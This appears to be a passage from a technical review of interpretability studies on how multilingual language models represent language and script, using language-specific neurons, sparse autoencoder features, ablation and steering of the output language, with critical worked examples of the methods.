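Like raw distances, activation strengths depend on how long a layer's vectors are. Unless the SAE corrects for this, a feature can have a higher activation in layer 28 than in layer 3 while making up the same share of the vector. Monolinguality depends on vector length in the same way.

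Selectivity varies most between related languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250, or 76% of the Dutch neurons and 59% of the Afrikaans ones. In Llama 2 70B, about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters. That model's roughly 23,000 language-specific neurons belong to an average of 1.5 languages each, so many of them are specific to a group of languages.

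A neuron's measured selectivity also depends on which languages the study includes. A neuron might be active on 60% of Swedish, Danish and Norwegian tokens and never on anything else. If Swedish is the only Scandinavian language in the study, the neuron's LAPE is 0 and it looks perfectly specific to Swedish. If all three are included, its LAPE is ln 3, or 1.10. In a study of 21 languages, where the maximum is ln 21, or 3.04, that could still be low enough for the neuron to be classed as language-specific, but it would count towards all three languages.

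### Why English has so few

LAPE assigned 836 neurons in Llama 2 70B to English and between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of the other six languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found the fewest language-specific neurons for English across the models it tested, and very high proportions for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some of them. Wong and colleagues likewise found fewer sparse features for English than for other languages in Llama 3.1 8B, and the top English feature was barely active even on English text.

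Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* suggests that this dominance leads to broader, more distributed features, and Wong and colleagues suspect that English is entangled with general concepts. These explanations are compatible. If the units that process English are also used heavily for other languages, a score designed to find units exclusive to one language will miss them.

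For example, suppose a neuron is active on 60% of English tokens and 25% of tokens in each of six other languages. It is more than twice as likely to fire on English as on any of the others, but its LAPE is 1.88, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages, so it would not count as language-specific. There is some evidence that SAE features behave like this. In Wong and colleagues' study, features that weren't specific to any language were active on all five languages, but somewhat more on English.

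If dominance in the training data is the cause, the gap should shrink in a model trained on less English than Llama 2, such as BLOOM. Adding up Tang and colleagues' layer counts for BLOOM 7B gives:

| Language | Share of BLOOM's training text | Language-specific neurons |
|---|---|---|
| English | 33.7% | 445 |
| Chinese | 18.1% | 653 |
| French | 14.5% | 680 |
| Spanish | 12.2% | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 3.0% | 551 |
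| Indonesian | 1.4% | 2,823 |

English still has the fewest, but the gap is much smaller than in Llama 2 70B, where Chinese had about six times as many. Vietnamese breaks the pattern, with fewer neurons than Spanish despite having a quarter as much text. In Llama 2 70B, Indonesian and French have almost the same number of neurons, though the training data had about five times as much French. A language's share of the training text may explain why English is an exception, but not the order of the other languages.

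LangFIR's filter could also remove English features for a reason unrelated to how the model represents English. A vocabulary built mostly from English text contains many English words. If 40% of the tokens were English, a random sequence of 30 would almost certainly include at least one. A feature that responds to English words would be active on every random sequence, so the filter would discard it. If only 1% of the tokens were Portuguese, about 26% of the sequences would contain one, and a similar feature for Portuguese would survive. Wong and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. It can't explain the neuron counts, because LAPE doesn't use random tokens.

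Some studies do find English features. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* reports features specific to each of its five languages and argues that this counts against a strong bias towards English. Andrylie and colleagues show two English features from the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They had another language model describe each feature from examples of text that activates it. One description mentions idioms, filler words and fragments of conversation, and the other mentions numbers, dates and proper nouns in formal writing. Neither mentions English, so the features may track kinds of wording within English rather than the language itself. Deng and colleagues left English out of most of their analysis because it often behaves differently from other languages.

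Although English has few units of its own, it isn't necessarily hard to detect or produce. In Martins and Dunn's 200-language test, the probe recognised English about as well as Portuguese in most layers, and *CLaS-Bench* steered a model into English using only neurons chosen by LAPE. A model could also represent English by the absence of other languages' features. If the Spanish, Portuguese and French features are all at zero, a linear probe can detect English as easily as it could from an active English feature.

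### What else shapes the profile

A layer profile also depends on where in the layer researchers measure. MLP neurons, and SAEs trained on MLP outputs, show what a single layer computes. An SAE trained on the residual stream also picks up what attention and earlier layers have added. If the MLP in layer 3 added a lasting Portuguese signal to the residual stream, SAEs trained on that stream could find a Portuguese feature in every layer from 3 to 32, while SAEs trained on MLP outputs would find it only in layer 3.

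For this reason, the rise in neuron counts from layer 16 of Llama 3.1 doesn't contradict Kim and Lee's finding that probes on the residual stream could identify the language after one layer. The neurons may cluster late because most language-specific processing, such as choosing Portuguese words, happens there. When Andrylie and colleagues multiplied their features by the unembedding matrix, features from shallow layers mostly favoured generic, English or mixed-language tokens, while deeper ones increasingly favoured tokens of their own language. Using the logit lens, Gurgurov and colleagues found that words in the target language appear mainly in layers 25 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, close to where the neurons cluster.

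However, Wong and colleagues found fewer features in the middle layers, whereas the count would stay flat or rise if the signal simply stayed in the residual stream. Perhaps the signal changes form in the middle layers, or the SAEs there use more of their limited features for content. Their study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody has yet compared SAEs on both sites using the same model, languages and thresholds.

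Whether a language gets its own feature also depends on the SAE's training data, because learning a direction that rarely comes up does little to reduce the SAE's error. If only one in 10,000 training tokens is Portuguese, the SAE may represent Portuguese with a feature for all Romance languages, or leave it out of its reconstruction of the activation. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model itself doesn't represent the language.

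Deng and colleagues list the lack of curated multilingual training data as a limitation of the SAEs they used. Andrylie and colleagues used SAEs trained on a multilingual collection of web text for Llama 3.2 1B and on mainly English text for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found language-specific features concentrated in the middle and late layers of all three models. The type of training text therefore doesn't seem to cause the late peak, but the models also differ, and the SAEs could still miss features for particular languages.

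SAEs are not always available. *CLaS-Bench* could find them for only five of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (4, 12, 18, 20 and 25) and for none of the layers of Aya Expanse 8B. A profile based on those five layers could not show a peak in the model's first few or last few layers.

Thresholds can hide a peak even when every layer has data. LAPE selects the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons in the whole model, so whether a neuron is selected depends on the scores in other layers. In a model with 30 layers of 1,000 neurons each, LAPE selects 300. If the late layers contain 300 neurons with scores of 0.30, and layer 2 contains 200 with scores of 0.35, the profile will show nothing at layer 2. Raising the limit to 2% would reveal all 200. The activity cut-off has a similar effect, because a layer whose neurons rarely fire on more than half of the tokens has few candidates, however selective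 those neurons are. That may be one reason why the early layers of BLOOM look empty.

LangFIR applies its threshold to each layer separately, so selection in one layer doesn't affect another. However, requiring a feature to be active on every sentence is strict. A feature that fires on a random tenth of Portuguese tokens would be active on about 96% of 30-token sentences, so it would pass a threshold of 80% but almost certainly fail one of 100%. Wong and colleagues found that the number of features is fairly stable between those two thresholds, though the 100% threshold may exclude some weaker features. Deng and colleagues avoid a threshold by ranking the features in each layer and taking the top few. Since this selects the same number of features in every layer, their method can compare feature strength across layers but can't show how the number of features varies.

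## Language or script

Feature 13788 in Gemma 2 2B responds strongly to Chinese text, but it could represent the Chinese language or only Chinese characters. One way to find out is to write the same sentences in Latin letters and see whether the feature still responds. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to whole sets of language-specific units and concludes that they mostly track the script. Studies of Serbian, which people write in two alphabets, seem to support the opposite conclusion.

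### Rewriting languages in Latin letters

Verma and colleagues used LAPE, the entropy score that finds units active mainly on one or a few languages, to select neurons and SAE features in two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Nine of their eleven languages, including Hindi, Russian and Chinese, don't use the Latin alphabet. They romanized FLORES+ sentences in these languages (that is, rewrote them in Latin letters) with a standard program, and then selected the units again from scratch. To compare the two selections for a language, they used Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

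J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Values in between look lower than one might expect. For example, two sets of 100 units that share 46 have a similarity of 46/154, or 0.30.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity between the units for native-script text and those for romanized text was typically below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. Even adding diacritics to romanized Hindi produced a largely different set of units. Low overlap is expected in the first layers, because the two versions start from different tokens, but it continued in later layers. Neuron overlap peaked at about 0.3 near layer 9 of 16, while SAE feature overlap stayed low at every depth. (In Gemma 2 2B, both rose somewhat in the middle layers.) Overlap with English units was near zero.

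Larger models showed more overlap. The average was about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.11 in the 1B model. For two sets of equal size, this means they share about 40% of their units in the 8B model and 20% in the 1B model.

Perhaps the models simply can't read romanized text. To rule this out, Verma and colleagues had them translate both versions into English and scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference translation:

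| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Both models clearly understand romanized Russian, so poor comprehension can't explain its low overlap. They understand little romanized Japanese or Urdu, and we wouldn't expect a model to activate its Japanese units on text it can't recognise as Japanese.

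### How selection can split a shared signal

A more serious problem with the comparison is that romanizing other languages can change which neurons LAPE selects for English. Romanizing leaves English text as it is, yet Verma and colleagues found English neurons that LAPE selected only in the native-script run. If the English sentences were the same in both runs, the other languages must have changed the selection. A neuron that responds to Latin letters is active almost only on English and Spanish when Hindi is in Devanagari and Russian is in Cyrillic. Once all eleven languages are in Latin letters, the neuron is active on all of them, and LAPE rejects it. Romanizing one language at a time would avoid this.

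LAPE selects units that few languages share, so the sets for any two unrelated languages should have little in common. The near-zero overlap with English therefore doesn't show that the model processes romanized Hindi and English differently.

Thresholds can make a small difference between scripts look like a complete one. Suppose 100 neurons fire on 55% of Hindi tokens in Devanagari and 50% of romanized ones, and another 100 do the reverse. With an activity cut-off of 51.5%, the value Tang and colleagues used for Llama 2 70B, the sets selected for the two scripts don't overlap, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. But each neuron is over 90% as active in one script as in the other, so a probe that added up all 200 could recognise Hindi equally well in both. Similarly, an SAE feature must be active on at least 98% of the examples in some language to be selected, so one that fires on 99% of Hindi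 sentences in Devanagari and 97% of romanized ones would pass only in Devanagari.

None of this proves that a shared signal exists. It means that disjoint sets of selected units are weak evidence against one.

### Shuffled words and language families

Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the script and vocabulary but destroys the grammar. The selected units changed much less than under romanization. Overlap with the original units averaged around 0.6 and often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and Russian. SAE features for several Latin-script languages were less stable.

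Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so shuffling their words requires a program that finds the word boundaries. The description of the method doesn't mention one, and if the shuffling relied on spaces, these texts would hardly have changed. The lack of spaces can't be the whole explanation, because Korean and Russian use them.

Shuffling the words of a sentence can't show whether the units represent its language or its script. A shuffled Portuguese sentence is still obviously Portuguese, because its words are Portuguese. The result suggests that the units depend little on syntax, which we would expect whether they represent the language, its alphabet or its most common words.

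The researchers looked for deeper linguistic structure using lang2vec, a database that describes languages by family, syntax and phonology (sound system). For each unit, they fitted a linear model to predict a property of a language from the unit's average activation on that language, and tested the model on languages it hadn't seen. They took the best-predicted property in each category. In Llama 3.2 1B, SAE features predicted language family from the early layers, but phonology mainly in the deepest ones.

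The early result may reflect script, since related languages often share one. Russian and Bulgarian are Slavic languages written in Cyrillic, and Hindi and Marathi are Indo-Aryan languages written in Devanagari. With so few languages and so many properties, some predictions will also succeed by chance. Repeating the analysis with the properties assigned to the wrong languages would show how many predictions succeed this way.

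But script alone doesn't easily explain why the units that LAPE selected for a language in both scripts predicted its typology better than those it selected in only one. These shared units may be few, but they seem to contain much of the information about what kind of language the text is in.

### Disrupting the selected neurons

Verma and colleagues then tested what the neurons do. As a model processed Hindi, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with their averages on English text, and vice versa. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its value in the unmodified model:

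| Neurons replaced | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, selected in both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Hindi, selected only in native script | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| English, selected in both runs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| English, selected only in the native-script run | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |

In both Llama models, replacing the native-only neurons had a larger effect than replacing the shared ones, which supports the view that script-specific neurons matter more for the output. The researchers found that the model had often switched from Hindi to English, which is easier for it to predict, so the fall to 0.31 isn't an improvement. However, the direction of the effect varies between models, and in Gemma the shared Hindi neurons mattered more.

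The perplexities also look strange, because the reported changes imply that Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of about 2,400 on ordinary English sentences before any intervention, far higher than one would expect of a working model. The ratios are therefore more reliable as evidence that something changed than as a measure of how much it changed.

The shuffling experiment provides the best evidence for script. When the researchers zeroed the Hindi neurons that LAPE had selected for both normal and shuffled text, perplexity rose 2.8-fold in Llama 3.2 1B and 4.3-fold in Llama 3 8B, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The 1B model also began to mix scripts within a word, writing the name "Lockwood", for example, with a Devanagari first letter and the rest in Latin script. Zeroing random neurons didn't cause this mixing, so the selected neurons seem to help the model stay in one script.

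### Serbian in two alphabets

Sripad Karne raises a further problem with romanized text in the second of two studies of Serbian. Models rarely encounter most languages in romanized form, so romanizing a text makes it less natural as well as changing its script. Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers regularly use both Latin and Cyrillic. A program can also convert one script into the other without losing anything.

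In *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), Karne wrote 30 Serbian sentences in both Latin and Cyrillic and compared all the SAE features active at the last token, in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Across the two scripts, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.58 for the same sentence and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The same-sentence similarity rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

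*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) extends the comparison to 300 FLORES+ sentences and every layer of Gemma 3 27B:

| Pair of sentences | What differs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English original and paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, wording and language | 0.39 |

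Changing the script altered fewer features than changing the language or rephrasing the sentence. Across layers, similarity between scripts stayed high until a sharp drop near the output, while similarity between Serbian and Russian declined throughout the second half of the model. If these patterns reflect language and script, the model distinguishes the languages well before it selects an alphabet. Karne treats this as only suggestive because the baselines for unrelated sentences stayed roughly flat in the later layers.

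These results may be compatible with those of Verma and colleagues, because the two sets of studies count different things. Karne counts every active feature, and most of them presumably concern content. Suppose a sentence activates 15 features in each script and 13 are the same. The similarity is 13/17, or 0.76, but the two features that differ in each script could be the language-specific ones.

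The choice of token also matters. Karne's measure uses only the last token of a sentence, which is usually a full stop, the same character in both alphabets. A feature that responds directly to Cyrillic letters would be active on the words but might not be active on the full stop, in which case Karne's measure would miss it. Verma and colleagues count activity on all tokens.

Comparing unrelated sentences comes closer to isolating language, because they share no content. In Karne's first study, unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts had a similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. Something about Serbian therefore seems to carry over between scripts. But the gap between the two similarities shrank from about 0.17 in the smallest model to 0.05 in the largest.

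### Changing the script and keeping the language

If a model represents language and script separately, it should be possible to change one without the other. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Latin Substrate*. They computed the difference between the mean activations for native and romanized forms of Hindi and Arabic sentences at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding this difference to the activations as the model ran made it answer Hindi questions in Hindi written in Latin letters, with the meaning largely intact.

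A vector averaged over Hindi and Arabic usually worked on languages in other scripts too, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. Reversing it pushed Latin-script languages towards several different scripts. Polish sometimes drifted into Cyrillic, Indonesian into Thai script and French into Arabic script. The vector therefore seems to distinguish Latin from non-Latin writing, whatever the language.

Changing the script doesn't always preserve the language. The researchers also changed the script by patching ten attention heads, the separate components that make up a layer's attention. In one example, a Marathi request for a short story got an answer in Latin letters, but in Hindi rather than Marathi. The model also answered in Hindi when it was given the romanized request without patching. Romanization can apparently make a less common language harder for the model to identify, which would also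 lower the overlap that Verma and colleagues measured.

The Fisher ratio between the scripts peaked in the later layers, and the probe's accuracy rose with depth from near chance to nearly perfect. The near-chance accuracy is odd because Devanagari and Latin text share almost no tokens, so an average of the embeddings should be enough to tell them apart. It may be due more to how the researchers fitted the probe than to the model. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) found that Whisper, a speech-to-text model, separates Serbian Cyrillic from Serbian Latin in every layer of its decoder. Because the input is sound, this separation can only reflect the script of the output.

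A model's representation of meaning seems to depend little on script. *RomanLens* (2025) patched the concept of a Hindi word into a prompt that translates a Malayalam word into Italian, and the model's predictions were almost the same whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari or in Latin letters. The paper also found that when Gemma 2 9B writes in a non-Latin script, Latin spellings of the word often appear in the logit lens a few layers before the native characters. In an example from Gurgurov and colleagues, Llama 2 13B copies the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari. Pieces of the word's Latin spelling, *kaduva*, appear first, so the model represents the Malayalam word, and not only the concept of a tiger, before it represents the right letters.

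### Telling the two apart

Script can't be the only thing that separates languages in these models. Spanish and Portuguese form distinct clusters even though they share a script, and the vectors for Hindi and Urdu are close despite their different scripts. But a language is easier to identify when no other language shares its script. Martins and Dunn's classifier nearly always recognised Thai, the only language in its script, but often confused Hindi with other languages written in Devanagari.

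Script cannot fully explain why a model separates languages that share an alphabet, but vocabulary might, because these languages still differ in their most common words, such as "and", which is *y* in Spanish and *e* in Portuguese. A stricter test uses a sentence that is valid in two languages and changes only its context, so the words stay the same.

A more direct test would train a probe on native scripts and apply it to romanized text. If the probe still identified Hindi, the native and romanized versions would have to share a language signal. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a probe trained on Hindi only in Devanagari may learn the script instead. A better test would train the probe to distinguish Serbian from Russian when both are in Cyrillic, then apply it to both languages in Latin letters.

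Even then, the change of script could mislead the probe. If Latin script adds the same vector s to every activation, the probe's score becomes

w · (h + s) + b = (w · h + b) + w · s

The extra term, w · s, is the same for every sentence, and if it is large enough, the probe will classify them all as Serbian or all as Russian. Accuracy would then fall to 50%, even though the direction that separates the languages hadn't changed. Subtracting each script's mean activation beforehand removes the extra term, provided that both scripts have the same balance of languages.

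High accuracy after this correction would mean that one direction separates the languages in both scripts. If accuracy stayed at chance but a new probe trained on the Latin versions did well, the model would be encoding the difference separately for each script, as Verma and colleagues believe. Nobody appears to have run this test on a text-generating model. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of research on transliteration, notes that little of it concerns such models.

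A claim that a layer represents language identity needs controls for several other explanations:

| What else could explain the result | Control |
|---|---|
| The alphabet | Compare two languages in one script, and one language in two scripts that people really use |
| Common words and word pieces | Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the tokens, or put identical words in different contexts |
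| Failure to understand the rewritten text | Test translation from each script, language by language |
| A change in the comparison languages | Rewrite one language at a time |
| Selection thresholds | Compare how active the same units are in both scripts, as well as which units pass |

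## Changing the output language at different depths

A direction can separate Portuguese from Spanish perfectly without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers edit the activation while the model runs, either removing a direction (ablation) or adding one (steering). Removing a language's features does the most damage in the later layers, while steering can change the output language with the smallest edit when applied in the early layers.

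### Removing a direction

Let d be a direction scaled to length 1 and x a token's activation. The dot product d · x measures how far the activation extends along d, and directional ablation subtracts exactly that much of d:

x′ = x − (d · x) d

Afterwards, d · x′ is 0 and the components at right angles to d are unchanged. Deng and colleagues did this with SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Working on one layer at a time, they removed the two features most specific to a target language and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A rise of 0.69 (ln 2) means the correct token has typically become half as likely. The loss rose much more on text in the target language than on text in other languages, but the increase varied greatly between layers.

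Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with features found by their method, LangFIR, testing on 100 sentences per language that were not used to find the features. Again, the loss rose mainly for the language whose features they removed, and the rises were generally larger in later layers. This increase across layers was weaker for Chinese than for Portuguese, German or Polish. Removing the English features changed almost nothing in most layers, which is expected because those features are barely active even on English text.

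Removing a direction may have larger effects in later layers because fewer layers remain to restore the language information, rather than because that information is concentrated there. After a removal at layer 5, the activations still contain the words of the text, so the next 27 layers can infer the language again and write it back into the residual stream. After layer 30, hardly any layers remain to do this. Removing the direction at a given layer and at every later layer would show how much this restoration matters.

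A model may also encode the language redundantly. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both of the top French features raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. Deng and colleagues call this synergy. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was only about the sum. Redundancy would produce synergy, because if later layers keep predicting French as long as either feature is present, removing one does little and removing both does a lot. A small effect from ablating a single direction is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores the language at that layer.

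Wong and colleagues remove two features by subtracting their directions one after the other, which removes both completely only if the directions are at right angles. For example, if the directions have a cosine of 0.5 and the activation's projection onto each is 4, removing the first reduces the projection onto the second to 2. Removing the second then leaves a projection of −1 onto the first.

Setting a direction to zero can also affect one language more than another. If activations average 8 along a direction on Portuguese text and 0 on Spanish text, ablation removes a large component from the Portuguese activations and little or nothing from the Spanish ones. Part of the difference in loss would then come from the size of the change. Removing an equally large component from the Portuguese activations along an unrelated direction would show how much of the rise in loss is general damage.

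Finally, we can't tell from a rise in loss on Portuguese text what the model would have written instead. It may have started to predict Spanish words, or become worse at choosing among Portuguese ones. Srivastav's experiment on Chinese prompts is closer to a test of the output language because it counted the Chinese characters in the model's output. It also found its large effect at the end of the model.

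### Adding a direction

Steering adds a vector v, usually scaled to length 1 first, so that the strength α is the length of the push:

h′ = h + α v / ‖v‖

If adding v to an activation makes the model write Portuguese, the later layers must respond to v. But the model may not rely on v when it writes Portuguese without this intervention, because a large addition can produce activations that ordinary text never produces. Ablation can show that the model relies on a direction, but not that the direction is enough to make it write in a particular language.

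Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, tried to change the output language with a single SAE feature. They took 1,000 English sentences with their translations into each of four languages (Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French), and computed how much more active each feature was, on average, in the translations. Call this difference Δ_j for feature j, whose direction is d_j. As the model processed English text, they added Δ_j to the feature's activation and decoded the change, which comes to

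h′ = h + Δ_j d_j

This is ordinary steering along one feature's direction, except that the data set the strength instead of the researcher.

They tested every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B separately. Changing one feature at one layer put up to 90% of outputs into the target language, according to fastText, and mid-to-late layers worked best. To check that the meaning survived, they compared outputs using the sentence encoder LaBSE. Their examples are fluent but only loosely preserve the meaning. Given the English opening "Artificial intelligence is important because", the French output says that it is the future and that businesses must prepare for a digital society. The Spanish output is about human intelligence, which it says no other animal has, and gives no reason why artificial intelligence is important.

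The intervention's strength varies with its depth in this design. Features in later layers tend to be more active, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, so Δ_j is probably larger there too. The advantage of mid-to-late layers may therefore come partly from a stronger intervention.

The result also seems to conflict with Qian and Scherrer's finding that changing language features in Gemma 3 4B did not change the output language. But they edited the activation at only one token, the colon before the answer, and the effect may not last beyond the first word. Steering methods usually repeat the edit. Wong and colleagues, for example, add their vector at the last token of every generation step, which pushes each new word towards Portuguese.

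### Eight methods on the same questions

*CLaS-Bench* offers the broadest comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it reports each method at a chosen layer and strength:

| Method | Layer | Right language | Relevance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 20 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | Many | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Request written in English | None | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
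| Request written in the target language | None | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 |
| Probe direction | 20 | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| Difference of means in SAE features | 25 | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 16 | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 4 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 |

The two middle columns show why a method's combined score is low. The model that grades relevance is instructed to ignore the answer's language, so a method that changes nothing will score high on relevance. It will score about 3% on language, because 70 of the 2,240 questions are already in the target language. Probe directions mostly fail this way, leaving answers relevant but rarely in the target language. With PCA, fastText assigns the output to the target language half the time, but the output rarely answers the question.

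The combined averages are harmonic means of the two column averages. Averaging the scores of the 32 languages instead gives 81.9 for the difference of means, 77.9 for neurons and 41.5 for probes, so the ranking of these three is the same.

Success also depends heavily on the language. The difference of means scores above 90 for 19 languages but only 8.5 for Tibetan, 15.6 for Maltese, 32.9 for Georgian, 42.1 for Kazakh and 49.8 for Swahili. A plain request works better for all five. The model responds in Maltese 95% of the time when asked to in English (though often with poor answers), compared with 9% when steered. It can evidently write some Maltese, so the problem must be the vector, or the layer and strength, which are the same for every language.

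Steering compares less favorably with prompting than the table suggests. Llama responds in English only 3.7% of the time when asked to, whereas Aya Expanse 8B follows instructions about language much better. On Aya, the request in English scores 90.2, steering by neurons 84.2 and steering by the difference of means 83.1. The benchmark's claim that the difference of means consistently beats every other method is therefore true only of Llama, and even there it has exceptions.

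The neuron method works almost as well as the difference of means, but it shows little about the effect of depth because it edits neurons throughout the model at once. It raises the target language's neurons to their usual level on text in that language, and it can also set other languages' neurons to zero. Doing both works better than only raising the target language's neurons, and editing 5% of neurons instead of 1% helps slightly.

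### A good classifier can be a poor steering vector

In *CLaS-Bench*, linear probes identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward, yet adding the probe's direction at layer 20 produced the right language only 34% of the time. LDA did even worse. A small example shows why a direction that identifies a language well can be poor at making the model write in it.

Suppose the Spanish and Portuguese means differ by 4 along one coordinate and by 1 along another, and the standard deviation within each language is 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The second coordinate separates the languages better, because the means are two standard deviations apart there and only one apart along the first. LDA divides each difference by its variance, which gives 4/16 = 0.25 and 1/0.25 = 4, so its direction lies almost entirely along the second coordinate.

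We can compare the two methods by pushing an average Spanish activation by 4.1, the distance between the two means, in each method's direction. The difference of means moves it by 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, to the average Portuguese activation. LDA moves it by 0.26 and 4.1, which leaves it close to the Spanish mean along the first coordinate and six standard deviations past the Portuguese mean along the second. If the first coordinate determines the output language in later layers, the LDA push will make the activation unusual, but the model will keep writing Spanish.

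A probe can also rely on whichever clue most clearly identifies the language. The results for individual languages fit this account. Greek, Hindi and Thai are each the only language in their script among the 32, so they should be among the easiest to recognise. Steering with the probe's direction scores 9.0, 13.4 and 24.2 on them respectively, against 88.4, 90.5 and 91.2 for the difference of means. A probe may be able to identify Greek from a trace of its alphabet alone, and its training does not reward finding what leads the model to write Greek.

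*CLaS-Bench* suggests that probes and LDA overfit to peculiarities of the training data. Apart from their statistics, the methods also differ in how much data they use and which languages they steer away from. The difference of means uses 10 million tokens per language and subtracts the mean of the source language, such as Spanish, while the probe learns from 100,000 samples and contrasts the target language with a mixture of others.

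PCA has a more basic problem. The benchmark subtracts a language's mean activation before looking for the directions of greatest variance. For Portuguese, this removes what all the Portuguese activations have in common, leaving mostly the differences among Portuguese texts. There is no reason to expect pushing activations along those directions to produce Portuguese.

LDA can sometimes steer about as well as the difference of means. Wong and colleagues found this on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, though LDA did far worse than the difference of means on Gemma 3. Their small dataset may have helped LDA. With 100 sentences per language, they probably had too few activations to estimate the variation along 4,096 coordinates. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every variance, which makes LDA more like the difference of means. In the example above, adding 100 to both variances changes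 the ratio between LDA's two coordinates from 1:16 to about 3.5:1, close to the 4:1 of the means.

### Early layers need less force

The benchmark also tested combinations of layer and strength. For the difference of means on Llama, a strength of 1 in the early layers is enough to bring the combined score above 80. Later layers need progressively more, and a strength of 5 works best around layer 20. Using that strength in an early layer severely damages the text, but it does little damage in late layers. The pattern is sharper for probe directions, where strengths of 1 and 2.5 work only in the very first layers and nothing weaker than 5 has much effect beyond layer 10.

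In this model, the languages are furthest apart in the last third of the layers, but the weak push did not work there. This suggests that the layer with the greatest separation is not the easiest to steer. The mismatch is clearer in Aya Expanse 8B. Its languages also separate most in the late layers, yet the benchmark's chosen setting for the difference of means is layer 4 of 32, with a strength of 10.

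Wong and colleagues gave models an English sentence and asked for a translation into "a target language" without naming it, using a steering vector to set the language. They measured how often the output was in the right language and, for those outputs only, the quality of the translation by BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors made from LangFIR's features produced the right language most often when applied in the early-to-middle layers, but BLEU was higher from the middle onward. The product of the two measures peaked in the middle layers, and both measures fell in the last few.

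They suggest that the middle layers hold richer representations of meaning, which are less disrupted by adding the vector, and that the output is largely determined by the last layers. But they used the same strength at every layer. A strength suited to layer 18, which they had selected on the same dataset, may be too weak for layer 30. The results from *CLaS-Bench* make that quite likely, so the decline in late layers doesn't show that they are bad places to steer.

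When they varied the strength instead, too little had no effect, and too much ruined the translation by making the model produce words in the target language that didn't make sense together. This would have counted as a success if they had checked only the output language.

### Is it only a matter of scale?

The residual stream is a running sum, so activations may well grow longer from layer to layer. That alone could explain why later layers need a stronger push. Before a layer reads the stream, it rescales the vector to a standard size, and what matters is then how large the push is relative to the activation. If v has length 1 and is at right angles to h, its share of the rescaled vector is

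α / √(‖h‖² + α²)

Suppose activations have length 5 in an early layer and 25 in a late one. The shares are:

| Strength | Early layer (length 5) | Late layer (length 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

A strength of 1 in the early layer would then have the same effect as a strength of 5 in the late one. A strength of 1 would barely affect the late layer, and a strength of 5 would overwhelm the early one. These hypothetical lengths reproduce everything that *CLaS-Bench* reports about the difference of means on Llama, including the late layers' apparent tolerance of strong steering.

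The benchmark doesn't report the lengths of real activations, so it doesn't show whether they grow that much. If every layer added a vector of the same length at right angles to the existing activation, the activation's length would grow with the square root of the number of layers. Between layers 4 and 20, it would increase by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A fivefold increase would require later layers to add longer vectors, or vectors that point the same way. Growth of the stream is a plausible explanation for the pattern, but these experiments don't establish it.

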